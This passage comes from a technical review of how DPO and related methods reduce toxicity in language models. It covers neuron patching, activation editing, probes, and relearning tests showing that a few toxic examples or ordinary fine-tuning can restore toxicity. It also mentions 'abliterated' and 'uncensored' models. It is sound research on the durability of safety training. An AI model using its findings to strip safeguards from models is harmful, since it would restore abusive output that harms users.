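They then used activation patching to measure how much a chosen set of neurons contributes to the drop in toxicity. They ran the original model with its weights unchanged, but fixed the activations of those neurons at their average values in the DPO-trained model. If patching lowers toxicity as much as DPO does, changing those activations is enough to produce the effect. If it hardly lowers toxicity, most of the effect probably comes from elsewhere.

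In GPT-2 medium, patching the 256 neurons lowered the toxicity score by 0.080, from 0.545 to 0.465. DPO lowered it by 0.335, so these neurons explain 24% of the effect. They explain even less in the newer models:

| Model | Untrained | After DPO | 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
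| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

An appendix lists Mistral-7B's score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191. The higher score would raise the model's share to 18%, which would not change the conclusion.

The researchers also tried a narrower definition, which counted a neuron as toxic only if the ten tokens it promotes most included a toxic word. GPT-2 medium had 59 such neurons, and the newer models had between 3 and 14. Patching them reproduced 20% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and less than 2% in each of the others.

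The 256 toxic neurons are only 0.26% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, yet they account for almost a quarter of the effect. Even so, they can't be the main explanation in any of the four models.

Two 2024 workshop versions of this research give other figures. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to toxic neurons, based on switching off the most toxic ones. That is a bigger intervention than DPO, which only lowers their activations. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) gives 4.9%, based on how much less the neurons contribute in the direction of a toxicity probe. That figure measures a change in the hidden state, not in the model's output.

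The version that Yang and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 reports the range of 2.5% to 24%. Its measure is the most relevant of the three because it sets activations to their post-DPO levels and scores the resulting text. The paper's separate results for four models differ widely, which is a good reason not to quote a single percentage for DPO in general.

### Four groups of neurons

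To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how far every MLP neuron pushes the hidden state in the direction of the probe. This depends on both the neuron's activation and its value vector. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model pushed less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed more. These opposing changes largely cancel out, leaving the overall reduction.

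The researchers sorted the neurons that changed in the helpful direction into four groups. A value vector can point towards toxicity or away from it, and the neuron's activation before DPO can be positive or negative. The activations in this table are invented, and each value vector has a strength of 1:

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Activation after DPO | Push towards toxicity before | Push towards toxicity after |
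|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Toxic | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Anti-toxic | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.50 | −0.55 |
| Anti-toxic | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

DPO lowers the activations of neurons with toxic value vectors and raises the activations of neurons with anti-toxic value vectors. Each change in the table reduces the push towards toxicity by 0.05. Lee and colleagues considered only neurons like those in the first row.

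In the two-neuron example, the offset moves the hidden state to (1, 0). Neuron 1's activation falls to 0.84, and neuron 2's rises from −0.16 to 0.84. Neuron 2's value vector lowers the score of "idiot", so the two cancel out and the MLP's contribution to the score falls from 2.11 to zero. Neuron 1 accounts for 1.11 of this drop and neuron 2 for the other 1.00, so measuring only neuron 1, the toxic neuron, would miss almost half of the effect.

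In the three newer models, each group makes up 20% to 30% of the helpful neurons. In GPT-2 medium, 90% of the helpful neurons have negative activations, mainly because 87% of all the model's neurons do.

Patching all four groups came close to reproducing DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two:

| Model | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity with four groups patched | Share of DPO's effect |
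|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.139 | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.138 | 117% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.260 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.278 | 85% |

Perplexity barely changed, but F1 fell by between 5% and 12%. In GPT-2 medium, patching only the groups in the first and last rows of the invented table was enough to match DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching those two groups reduced toxicity very little, and most of the reduction came when the researchers also patched the other two.

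The four groups cover every combination of value vector and activation, so every helpful neuron must fall into one of them. The evidence about DPO therefore comes from the patching results, not from the existence of the groups.

Those results also involve a selection effect. The researchers patched only neurons that had moved in the helpful direction and left out the 42% to 48% that had moved the other way, which is probably why patching could outperform DPO. Unrelated fine-tuning would also make some neurons push less towards toxicity, and patching only those might lower the score too. Comparing the two patches would be a useful control.

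That control is more important because the change in a neuron's activation had almost no correlation with its similarity to the probe, at most 0.004 in any model. A tiny bias spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons can still add up to a large effect, but a correlation this small makes it hard to tell which changes reduce toxicity and which are noise.

The grouping partly predicts the effect on output. When the researchers patched the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, the score rose in all four models. The conclusion that DPO works through many neurons is thus well supported, but it is less certain how precisely the four groups explain DPO.

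### Reducing toxicity by editing activations

If DPO works by changing many activations slightly, a similar effect should be possible without training. Yang and colleagues tested this with activation editing, which needs a toxicity probe but no preference pairs or DPO-trained model.

The method selects a share of the neurons in each group, starting with those most similar to the probe, and changes each activation by a small fraction $\alpha$ while the model runs:

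$$m'=m-\alpha|m|\ \text{ for toxic value vectors},\qquad m'=m+\alpha|m|\ \text{ for anti-toxic ones}.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, an activation of 0.50 becomes 0.495 if the value vector is toxic and 0.505 if it is anti-toxic. The researchers recommend editing 55% of the neurons, which gave these results:

| Model | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, editing | F1, untrained | F1, DPO | F1, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
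| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

Editing reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in every model, and it raised perplexity much less. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was 7.0 originally, 7.1 after editing and 14.7 after DPO.

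Editing neurons lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, whereas DPO hardly affected it. Editing 80% of the neurons brought Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity score down to 0.045 but lowered F1 by 17%. These drops matter because F1 usually responds only weakly to damage. Perplexity may not have reflected the damage because it isn't measured on text that the model writes itself, where small errors can build up. Some of the very low toxicity scores may therefore be due to poor text.

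The method is also less predictable than the explanation behind it suggests. Changing activations by 5% in 50% of the neurons reduced toxicity less, in all four models, than changing them by 1% in a slightly larger share. The larger change should have reduced toxicity more, unless the small difference in the share of neurons matters a great deal.

The researchers also tried a simpler replacement for the probe. They averaged the model's lists of numbers for five swear words and for five friendly words, such as "thanks" and "welcome", and used the difference between the two averages as the toxic direction. With 55% of neurons edited, this version left more toxicity than DPO in every model, although it roughly halved the original scores in three of them.

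Activation editing could suit a company that runs its own model and wants to adjust toxicity without retraining. It offers little protection if the weights are published, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the edit.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

According to both accounts, the capacity for toxic output survives DPO. Yang and colleagues found that value vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original versions, and they describe the toxic capabilities as thinly masked.

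The accounts differ on how training suppresses the toxicity that remains in the model. Lee and colleagues describe many small changes that reduce the activation of a few toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues find that the effect is spread across many neurons, most of which don't promote recognisably toxic words. Their experiments are more convincing on this point because they measured how much the toxic neurons contribute instead of inferring it from lower activations.

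Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, who studied NPO as well as DPO, provide some evidence that falls between the two accounts. They compared the 2,000 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe, the 2,000 pointing most strongly the opposite way, and 2,000 chosen at random from the rest. Both DPO and NPO changed activations more in the toxic and anti-toxic neurons than in the randomly chosen ones. On a sample prompt in GPT-2 small, both methods made small changes spread across many layers and tokens, whereas the team's own method, REPO, made larger and more concentrated changes.

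This doesn't necessarily conflict with the near-zero correlation that Yang and colleagues found, because Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. If toxic neurons change a lot but some go up and others go down, the average size of the changes will be large while the correlation stays close to zero.

The disagreement matters in practice. If a handful of neurons were responsible, a developer could monitor them after every update or try to remove them. But if the effect is spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons, monitoring 256 of them would miss most of it.

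It is harder to say which account implies a more fragile model. Yang and colleagues suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring toxicity back. But a widely distributed effect could also be sturdier, because later training would have to undo many small changes to reverse it. We can't tell which is right from their measurements, because they were made on a fixed model.

### What a probe can and cannot show

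If a probe can still separate toxic from non-toxic text using a model's hidden states, the model still represents the difference, but it isn't necessarily likely to write toxic text. Researchers nevertheless often cite successful probes as evidence that detoxification was superficial.

Representing toxicity is useful to a model even if it never produces any, because it has to recognise an insult to respond sensibly to it. A probe that reads hidden states while the model processes abusive text may only be detecting this recognition.

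Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained the base version of Gemma-3-1B to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. The model generated five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and each DPO pair used the least toxic response as the preferred text and the most toxic as the rejected text. In one version of the experiment, a text classifier scored the toxicity of the responses. Two other versions used probes that read the model's hidden states, either a single probe or the average of ten.

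After training, the researchers fitted new probes to each model and measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic response higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the base model on toxic comments.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
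| DPO, classifier as judge | 11% | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe as judge | 14% | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes as judge | 15% | 0.992 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments | 38% | 0.958 |

The untrained model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the test prompts. Toxicity was easiest to read in a model that had become less toxic than the untrained one, and slightly harder to read in the model that had become much more toxic. AUC, which measures how easily toxicity can be read, therefore doesn't reliably predict how often a model will write something toxic.

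Wehner and Fritz suggest that using probes as judges gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probes read. That is plausible, but they warn that their results, which come from one training run per method and only 100 test prompts, are noisy. They also say they cannot tell whether DPO removed the model's toxic reasoning or made its output non-toxic while toxic representations remained inside.

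The lowest figure, 0.770, is also weak evidence that ordinary DPO erases toxicity. Probes fitted before training still achieved an AUC of 0.866 on the same model, so the information about toxicity must still be there. The new probes failed to detect it, probably because a less toxic model generates fewer toxic responses to fit them on.

A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer represents toxicity. The probe can also fail because the representation is nonlinear. Suppose the hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are toxic, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are not. The rule is simple: a state is toxic when its two numbers have the same sign. A linear probe would still fail, because no weighted sum with a single threshold can separate the two pairs.

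Models can also represent toxicity in several directions. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples of the same data, and the average cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.25. Yang and colleagues separated the toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium into three main directions, which corresponded roughly to swearing, milder insults and sexual language. About 75% of the model's value vectors pointed towards toxicity in at least one of these directions and away from it in another. Erasing the direction one probe uses could leave plenty of information about toxicity in other directions, and a single probe may fail to separate kinds of abuse that a developer wants to distinguish.

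A developer using probes should run the original and detoxified models on the same saved texts, so that changes in what the models write don't affect the comparison. Fitting several new probes to each model, including at least one nonlinear probe, also helps. A simple classifier that uses only the words of each text is a useful baseline. If it does as well as the probes, the probes may be detecting little more than swear words in the input.

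### Whether intact features make toxicity easy to restore

Someone can accept all of this and still argue that the surviving features are dangerous because later training could easily bring the toxicity back. A model that still has value vectors for insults needs only slightly different activations to start using them again. It doesn't have to learn from scratch which words are abusive and when people use them, as it would if those vectors were gone.

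The small weight change that restored GPT-2 medium's toxicity supports this argument, since it shows that undoing the detoxification doesn't require a large change. But the researchers knew what kind of change to look for. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning on support tickets or recipes to make the same change, and it might even strengthen the changes that DPO made.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that ten toxic examples can undo much of DPO's effect. This is also consistent with the argument, but it doesn't show that intact features are the reason, because a model might learn toxicity quickly from examples whether or not it started with those features.

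Separating these explanations requires a training experiment. Researchers would take models with similar toxicity scores but different amounts of readable toxicity, train them all on the same data, and compare how quickly their scores rise. A model pretrained on text with very little abuse would be a useful control, because it would show how many examples a model needs to learn toxicity when it doesn't already have the features for it.

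## Testing whether further training brings toxicity back

A relearning test trains a detoxified model a little further and then measures its toxicity again. It is the most direct check of durability because it copies what a later user might do to the model, and it doesn't depend on probes or on any theory of how detoxification works. However, if toxicity rises, the old behaviour may have returned, or the model may have learned something new from the extra training.

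### Toxic examples and harmless text

Researchers test whether toxicity returns by training the detoxified model further, either on a few toxic examples or only on harmless text.

Training on toxic examples shows how easily somebody could make the model toxic on purpose. This matters most to publishers of open weights, but also to customers whose data accidentally contains abuse. If a company fine-tunes on 10,000 customer emails and one in a thousand is abusive, its training data includes ten abusive emails. The other 9,990 would probably dilute their effect, so training on ten toxic examples alone is a harsher test than the company's fine-tuning.

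Training on harmless text tests whether routine adaptation undoes the detoxification. For firms that adapt models and the services that sell them fine-tuning, this is a more common risk than training on toxic text. Harmless text can't teach the model new insults, so a large rise in toxicity is better evidence that the original behaviour survived than the same rise after training on toxic text. If toxicity stays low, the result applies only to the kind of text used, because encyclopaedia sentences and angry support tickets could have quite different effects.

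Researchers also test detoxified models without retraining them, by using hostile prompts or making changes while the model runs. A model that passes a relearning test can still fail these tests.

### Calculating the share regained

A useful summary of the result is the share regained, which is the part of the original toxicity reduction that the test reverses:

$$\text{share regained}=\frac{T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}}}{T_{\text{original}}-T_{\text{before}}}.$$

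Here $T_{\text{original}}$ is the model's toxicity score before detoxification, $T_{\text{before}}$ is its score after detoxification but before the relearning test, and $T_{\text{after}}$ is its score after the test. All three must come from the same scorer and the same prompts. A share of zero means the test brought back none of the removed toxicity, and 100% means the model is as toxic as it was originally. The share is negative if toxicity falls further during the test, and above 100% if the model becomes more toxic than it was originally.

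The share of the toxicity reduction that further training reverses can mislead when the original reduction was small. Suppose one method lowers toxicity from 0.50 to 0.45 and the score stays there after further training, while another lowers it from 0.50 to 0.20 and the score then rises to 0.30. Further training has reversed none of the first reduction and a third of the second, but the second model is still much less toxic. Reports should therefore always give the scores alongside the share.

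### Results after ten toxic examples

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) ran both forms of the test on GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B. They compared DPO and NPO with REPO, their own method, which changes hidden states directly.

For the toxic form, they picked ten toxic texts at random from Lee and colleagues' pairs and trained each detoxified model on them for three passes. They did this three times with different texts and averaged the results. For the harmless form, they used the non-toxic continuations from the same pairs. The table gives Perspective's mean toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, with the share regained in brackets. The untrained models scored 0.513 (GPT-2 medium) and 0.486 (Gemma-2B).

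| Model | Method | After detoxification | After toxic examples | After harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 (46%) | 0.237 (4%) |
| GPT-2 medium | NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 (52%) | 0.245 (5%) |
| GPT-2 medium | REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 (29%) | 0.207 (0%) |
| Gemma-2B | DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 (25%) | 0.304 (25%) |
| Gemma-2B | NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 (47%) | 0.453 (30%) |
| Gemma-2B | REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 (15%) | 0.216 (0%) |

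DPO lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.224. Further training on ten short texts raised it to 0.357, still well below the original score. This reversed (0.357 − 0.224) / (0.513 − 0.224), or 46%, of the reduction that DPO had achieved with thousands of preference pairs.

NPO did slightly worse than DPO on GPT-2 medium. NPO's percentages on Gemma-2B mean little, because it had barely reduced that model's toxicity. The original reduction was only 0.047, so a rise of 0.022 reversed 47% of it.

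REPO regained the least on both models. Its advantage is less clear on the paired test set, which resembles the training data and on which GPT-2 medium originally scored 0.281:

| GPT-2 medium, paired test set | DPO | NPO | REPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After detoxification | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.116 |
| After toxic examples | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.169 |
| Rise | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| Share regained | 41% | 43% | 32% |

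The three models' scores rose by almost the same amount. REPO ended lower mainly because it started lower, and its share is smaller partly because its original reduction was larger. But on RealToxicityPrompts, REPO's score rose clearly less than DPO's (0.088 versus 0.133), so the evidence that REPO's detoxification is more durable depends on the test set.

Gemma-2B regained less toxicity than GPT-2 medium after detoxification with either DPO or REPO, but this doesn't show that detoxification lasts longer in larger or newer models. The researchers trained all of GPT-2 medium's weights but used LoRA for Gemma-2B, and they used different learning rates for the two models in both detoxification and relearning. Either difference could account for the result.

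### Problems with the published figures

Further training on harmless examples is an easy test for GPT-2 medium, so the results are less reassuring than they look. The examples come from the same collection that supplied the preferred text for DPO and the retain text for NPO, so training on them again partly repeats the detoxification. A customer's own data would differ far more from that collection in style and subject.

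It is also unclear whether the researchers used 1,000 examples of harmless text, as the main text states, or 100, as the appendix states. For the main results, 100 is more likely, because the appendix also describes a further experiment on GPT-2 small with between 100 and 500 harmless examples. If so, the test was weaker than a reader of the main text would assume, because it used a tenth as many examples.

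Gemma-2B's DPO scores are identical after further training on toxic text and on harmless text, at 0.304 on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.169 on the paired test set. No other method produced the same pair of scores twice, so one row may be a copying error. If the scores come from the toxic training, the effect of harmless text on this model is unknown. If they come from the harmless training, harmless text alone reversed a quarter of DPO's effect, which would be much more worrying.

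The paper's text also reports some figures under the wrong test. It presents 0.207 for REPO, 0.245 for NPO and 0.237 for DPO as results on the paired test set, but the table lists them under RealToxicityPrompts. It gives 0.119 for REPO and 0.148 for both NPO and DPO as results after toxic examples, but the table lists them as results after harmless text. Anyone citing the paper should take the figures from the table.

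The table gives averages without their spread, so small differences may be noise. If the scores of individual continuations have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 1,199 prompts has a standard error of about 0.009. DPO's rise of 0.013 after harmless text is not much bigger than that. The rise of 0.133 after toxic examples is far too big to come from this kind of noise, but the result also varies with which ten texts are chosen, and three samples give only a rough estimate of that variation.

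The ICML conference lists a 2026 version of the paper, titled *REPO*. Its abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't resolve these discrepancies. The earlier abstract described DPO and NPO as "easily undone" by relearning, while the newer one describes them only as vulnerable to it. The newer wording fits the results better, since about half of the toxicity reduction on GPT-2 medium remained after relearning.

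### Separating recovery from new learning

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues interpret the rise in toxicity as a sign that DPO and NPO only mask toxic behaviour. Their experiment can't establish this, because training on ten toxic texts might also make a model toxic if it had no masked toxic behaviour to recover.

Results for two other methods in the study suggest that such texts do teach something new. Circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own hidden states on harmful text, lowered GPT-2 medium's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.513 to 0.332, but training on the ten toxic examples raised it to 0.678. The unlearning method RMU lowered Gemma-2B's score from 0.486 to 0.356, and relearning raised it to 0.579. A return to old behaviour can't explain scores above the original, so at least the excess must come from the new examples or from damage done by the detoxification.

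The missing control is to train other models on the same toxic texts with the same settings. One should be the original model. Ideally, another would be a model that has never seen toxic text. The following invented numbers show two ways this could turn out:

| Model | Before test | After test, case A | After test, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Detoxified | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
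| Never saw toxic text | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The detoxified model has the same scores and the same share regained, 48%, in both cases. In case A, all three models' scores rise by 0.14. The detoxified model learned toxicity no faster than a model that had none to recover, so the test gives no sign that anything survived detoxification. In case B, the score of the model that never saw toxic text rises by only 0.02, so about 0.12 of the detoxified model's rise depends on something it kept from its earlier training.

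When the training examples are toxic, the control also gives a more reasonable target than a share regained of zero, because even a perfectly erased model would learn from them. If toxicity rose as much in the model that never saw toxic text as it did in REPO's, then REPO's 29% on GPT-2 medium would be as good as erasure could achieve.

Training the original model takes little extra work, since its weights already exist, but it is an imperfect control. It already gives toxic text a fairly high probability, so training on the examples changes it less and its toxicity score has less room to rise. A small increase in that score wouldn't prove that the examples are ineffective at making a model more toxic.

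A model that has never seen toxic text is a better comparison, but it is expensive to make because it must be pretrained. Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B models with and without posts from 4chan. The models trained without those posts will still have seen a little abuse, but far less than the others. Researchers could detoxify a model trained with 4chan posts until it scored the same as one trained without them, then train both on the same toxic texts.

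### Harmless text that restores forgotten material

Unlearning researchers have dealt with the same ambiguity. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier relearning tests often trained on the material the model was meant to forget, so the model could answer the test questions by learning that material again. To avoid this, they use relearning text that is related to the forgotten material but doesn't contain the answers.

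In one experiment, researchers used NPO with LoRA to make zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, forget hazardous technical knowledge. GPT-4 graded its answers from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 5.92 to 1, the lowest possible grade. The researchers then trained the model on general background written from public articles, and the average rose to 5.08, regaining 83% of the lost points (4.08 of 4.92). The model also regained 83% when they used gradient ascent, the simpler method that NPO improves on, so NPO's greater stability did not make its unlearning more durable.

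This recovery is much larger than any in the toxicity study's test with harmless text. One reason may be that the relearning text was closely related to what the model had forgotten, while Wikipedia continuations have little to do with abuse. The researchers also found that LoRA made unlearning easier to reverse than training all the weights did, which is a warning for developers who detoxify with LoRA because it is cheaper.

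A smaller experiment shows how harmless text could have this effect. Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". They then made it forget the lists until it never wrote "Mark" after "Anthony". Finally, they trained it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" appeared nowhere in this text, but the model started writing it again.

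How often this happened depended on how strongly training had linked the two names. When the pair had appeared seven times in the lists, 17 training steps restored it in 100% of tests. With three appearances it came back in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. The kind of text mattered too:

| Relearning text | "Anthony Mark" restored |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
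| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No further training | 0% |

Many insults are stock phrases, so abuse contains plenty of strong links of this kind. For example, a swear word often follows "full of", and training on text that includes "full of" might bring the swear word back. However, the fragments in Hu and colleagues' experiment stopped before the next name, so they gave no alternative to "Mark". A recipe that describes a dish as "full of flavour" does give an alternative, which should make the swear word less likely. Support tickets that quote half an insult would be riskier than recipes, because the quotation stops before the swear word.

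*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that shared topic plays only a limited role in this kind of recovery and that shared sentence structure matters more. In its experiments, varying the sentence structure of the forget text reduced relearning. If the same is true of toxicity, a dataset's subject isn't enough to judge whether it is safe. For example, compliments beginning "You are such a" contain no abuse but share the form of a common insult. This is still a guess, because nobody seems to have tested it with toxicity scores.

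*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025) provides the clearest case for a comparison model. It studies unlearning in image classifiers, where the goal is for a model to no longer do well on particular training images. Unlearning reduced accuracy on those images to about 50%. The researchers then trained the models only on the images that were supposed to be remembered, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. A comparison model that had never trained on the forgotten images did not show this rise.

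The contrast rules out new learning as the main cause, because the same training would have helped the comparison model too. Image classification is very different from generating toxic text, but the same experimental design would apply directly.

### Toxicity after ordinary fine-tuning

Studies of released models test harmless text at a more realistic scale. Hawkins and colleagues trained developer-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, in 2024. For the four models with a public base version, that version can stand in for the original model when calculating the share regained. These figures are the percentages of outputs that a hate-speech classifier scored as toxic:

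| Model | Base version | Developer-tuned | After Dolly | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 197% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | −17% |

Three of the four models lost most or all of the reduction in toxicity that their developers had achieved. Ordinary instructions did more damage here than ten toxic examples did to the DPO-trained GPT-2 medium. The comparison is rough, because the developers used different methods and the classifier measures something narrower than Perspective does. Dolly is also at least 15 times larger than the harmless set in the DPO test. Still, given these results, it is risky to conclude from the small rise in GPT-2 medium's toxicity that harmless fine-tuning is safe.

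Of the 2,400 prompts, 1,400 came from the harshest part of RealToxicityPrompts or from sets about particular social groups, but the increase wasn't limited to those. Gemma-2B's rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7% on prompts sampled at random from the full collection, and from 1.5% to 14.6% on the harshest prompts. These rates come from greedy decoding, so they may miss some toxicity.

Later work on fine-tuning has mostly measured whether models comply with harmful requests, which differs from toxicity because a model can give dangerous instructions politely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured both in a Mistral and a Llama model while training them on Dolly. Mistral's average and maximum toxicity rose. Llama complied with more harmful requests after each additional pass over the data, but its average toxicity changed much less.

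Hawkins and colleagues also found that compliance and toxicity didn't always rise together in models that other people had published. An "abliterated" version of Gemma-2-2B, which its publisher had modified to refuse less, produced toxic text on 0.8% of prompts, against 0.6% for the original model. For an "uncensored" version of Llama-2-7B, the rate rose from 6.3% to 10.0%. A rise in compliance is therefore a reason to measure toxicity, since it doesn't show on its own whether toxicity has risen.

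### Reversion towards pretraining behaviour

Hawkins and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning simply makes models forget their safety training, each model's toxicity should approach that of its own pretrained base version.

Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B fit this prediction quite well, since both ended up slightly less toxic than their base versions. The other two models don't fit it. Gemma-2B had the least toxic base version of the four but was the most toxic after training on Dolly, while Llama-2-7B had the most toxic base version and ended up the least toxic. Four models are too few to settle the matter, but simple reversion doesn't explain where they ended up.

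The new data could also play a part. Fine-tuning might weaken the developer's safety training, and the style of the new data might then determine how toxic the model becomes. Training the base versions on Dolly as well would help test this. If the base version of Gemma-2B's toxicity also rose to about 8.8%, the dataset would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 5.0%, the tuned model's rise would need another explanation, such as an interaction between the two rounds of fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues trained only the tuned versions, so their study lacks this comparison too.

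For a base model detoxified with DPO, pretraining behaviour is the behaviour of the original model, and the share regained measures how far the model has returned to it. Further training on harmless text might plausibly cause such a return, because DPO usually makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and training on ordinary text favours any change that corrects this. Reversing part of DPO's effect could be one such change, and DPO moves the weights so little that the original weights are close to the current ones.

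On this reasoning, detoxification should be less durable when it reduces fluency more. GPT-2 medium's perplexity rose by only about 7% under DPO, so training on harmless text had little fluency to restore, which may be another reason why the model's toxicity hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity doubled in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so training that model on ordinary text and measuring its toxicity again would be a good test of the idea.

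### Tests on newer and larger models

Evidence on models above 8 billion parameters comes from studies of harmful responses rather than toxicity. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models for one pass over Dolly, then scored their responses to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers compared the standard models with versions from which they had pruned weights involved in producing harmful responses.

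| Model | Standard, after Dolly | Pruned, after Dolly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 | −88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 | −59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 | −32% |

Harmless fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in all three standard models, including the one with 32 billion parameters. The increase was smaller in the pruned versions, which is some evidence that the parts left inside a model affect how easily bad behaviour returns. Comparisons of fixed models can't show this effect. Pruning helped much less in the largest model, but with only three models from two families, it's unclear whether size is the reason.

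In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) ran the most careful relearning tests of NPO so far. All three also worked on the study of how DPO reduces toxicity. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion at a time. Of their five tasks, the closest to detoxification was making the models less likely to give harmful responses about animal abuse. They measured the average probability the models gave to each token of such responses, so the results aren't comparable with toxicity scores.

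Their design fixes several weaknesses of the toxicity study:

- Every method may change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text only by the same small amount. A method therefore can't look durable just because it damaged the model more.
- They tuned every method separately, over 30 trials, for the lowest harmful probability after relearning. Untuned settings, which may have held NPO back on Gemma-2B, are less of a concern.
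- The relearning examples and the test examples don't overlap.
- They measured the model throughout ten passes of relearning and reported the worst result, because more training doesn't always restore more. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, recovery peaked and then declined after about 40 steps.

On the animal abuse task with Llama-3.1-8B, the best older methods matched the researchers' new method, RepSelect, before relearning. Relearning completely reversed the effect of those older methods, while RepSelect still reduced the probability of each token by about 13%. This reduction compounds over a whole response, so a 50-token response keeps about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87^50).

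The researchers also noticed that longer unlearning runs gave better results before relearning but worse results after it. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest toxicity score may therefore get one of the less durable ones. A small relearning test on several checkpoints would show whether this is happening.

Unlike the toxicity study, *RepSelect* includes the relearning curve of the original model, which had not been through unlearning. The harmful tendencies were largely suppressed in that model too, and training on harmful examples brought them out. Some of the rise in an unlearned model's harmful behaviour would therefore have happened even without unlearning. A test that compares the unlearned model only with the original's score before relearning would count the whole rise as recovery.

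Even a well-designed test covers only the kinds of further training its designers tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn that flawed evaluations of safeguards for open-weight models can create a false sense of security and lead to bad decisions about releasing the models. For toxicity, a developer should at least vary the harmless dataset, the amount of training and the random seed, and include data similar to what customers are likely to use. If one reasonable setting restores most of the toxicity, that result matters more than the average over many settings, which would hide it.

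## Training objectives meant to prevent relearning

DPO and NPO lower the probability of toxic text under the model's current weights, but neither loss accounts for later training of those weights. Several newer methods are meant to make toxicity harder to bring back, either by erasing it from the hidden states or by looking for weights that further training can't easily reverse. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from other kinds of unlearning. REPO seems to be the only one with published relearning results for toxicity.

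### How REPO works

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO (representation erasure-based preference optimisation) with DPO and NPO. REPO uses the same preference pairs but works on hidden states instead of the probabilities of whole texts. It adds a small classifier, the discriminator, which takes one token's hidden state after the model's last layer and estimates the probability $q_t$ that the token comes from a toxic text. The discriminator has two layers with 16 units between them, so it adds almost no computation to training.

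The discriminator and the language model train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell toxic from non-toxic tokens, and the language model learns to produce hidden states that the discriminator can't tell apart. The discriminator's loss is

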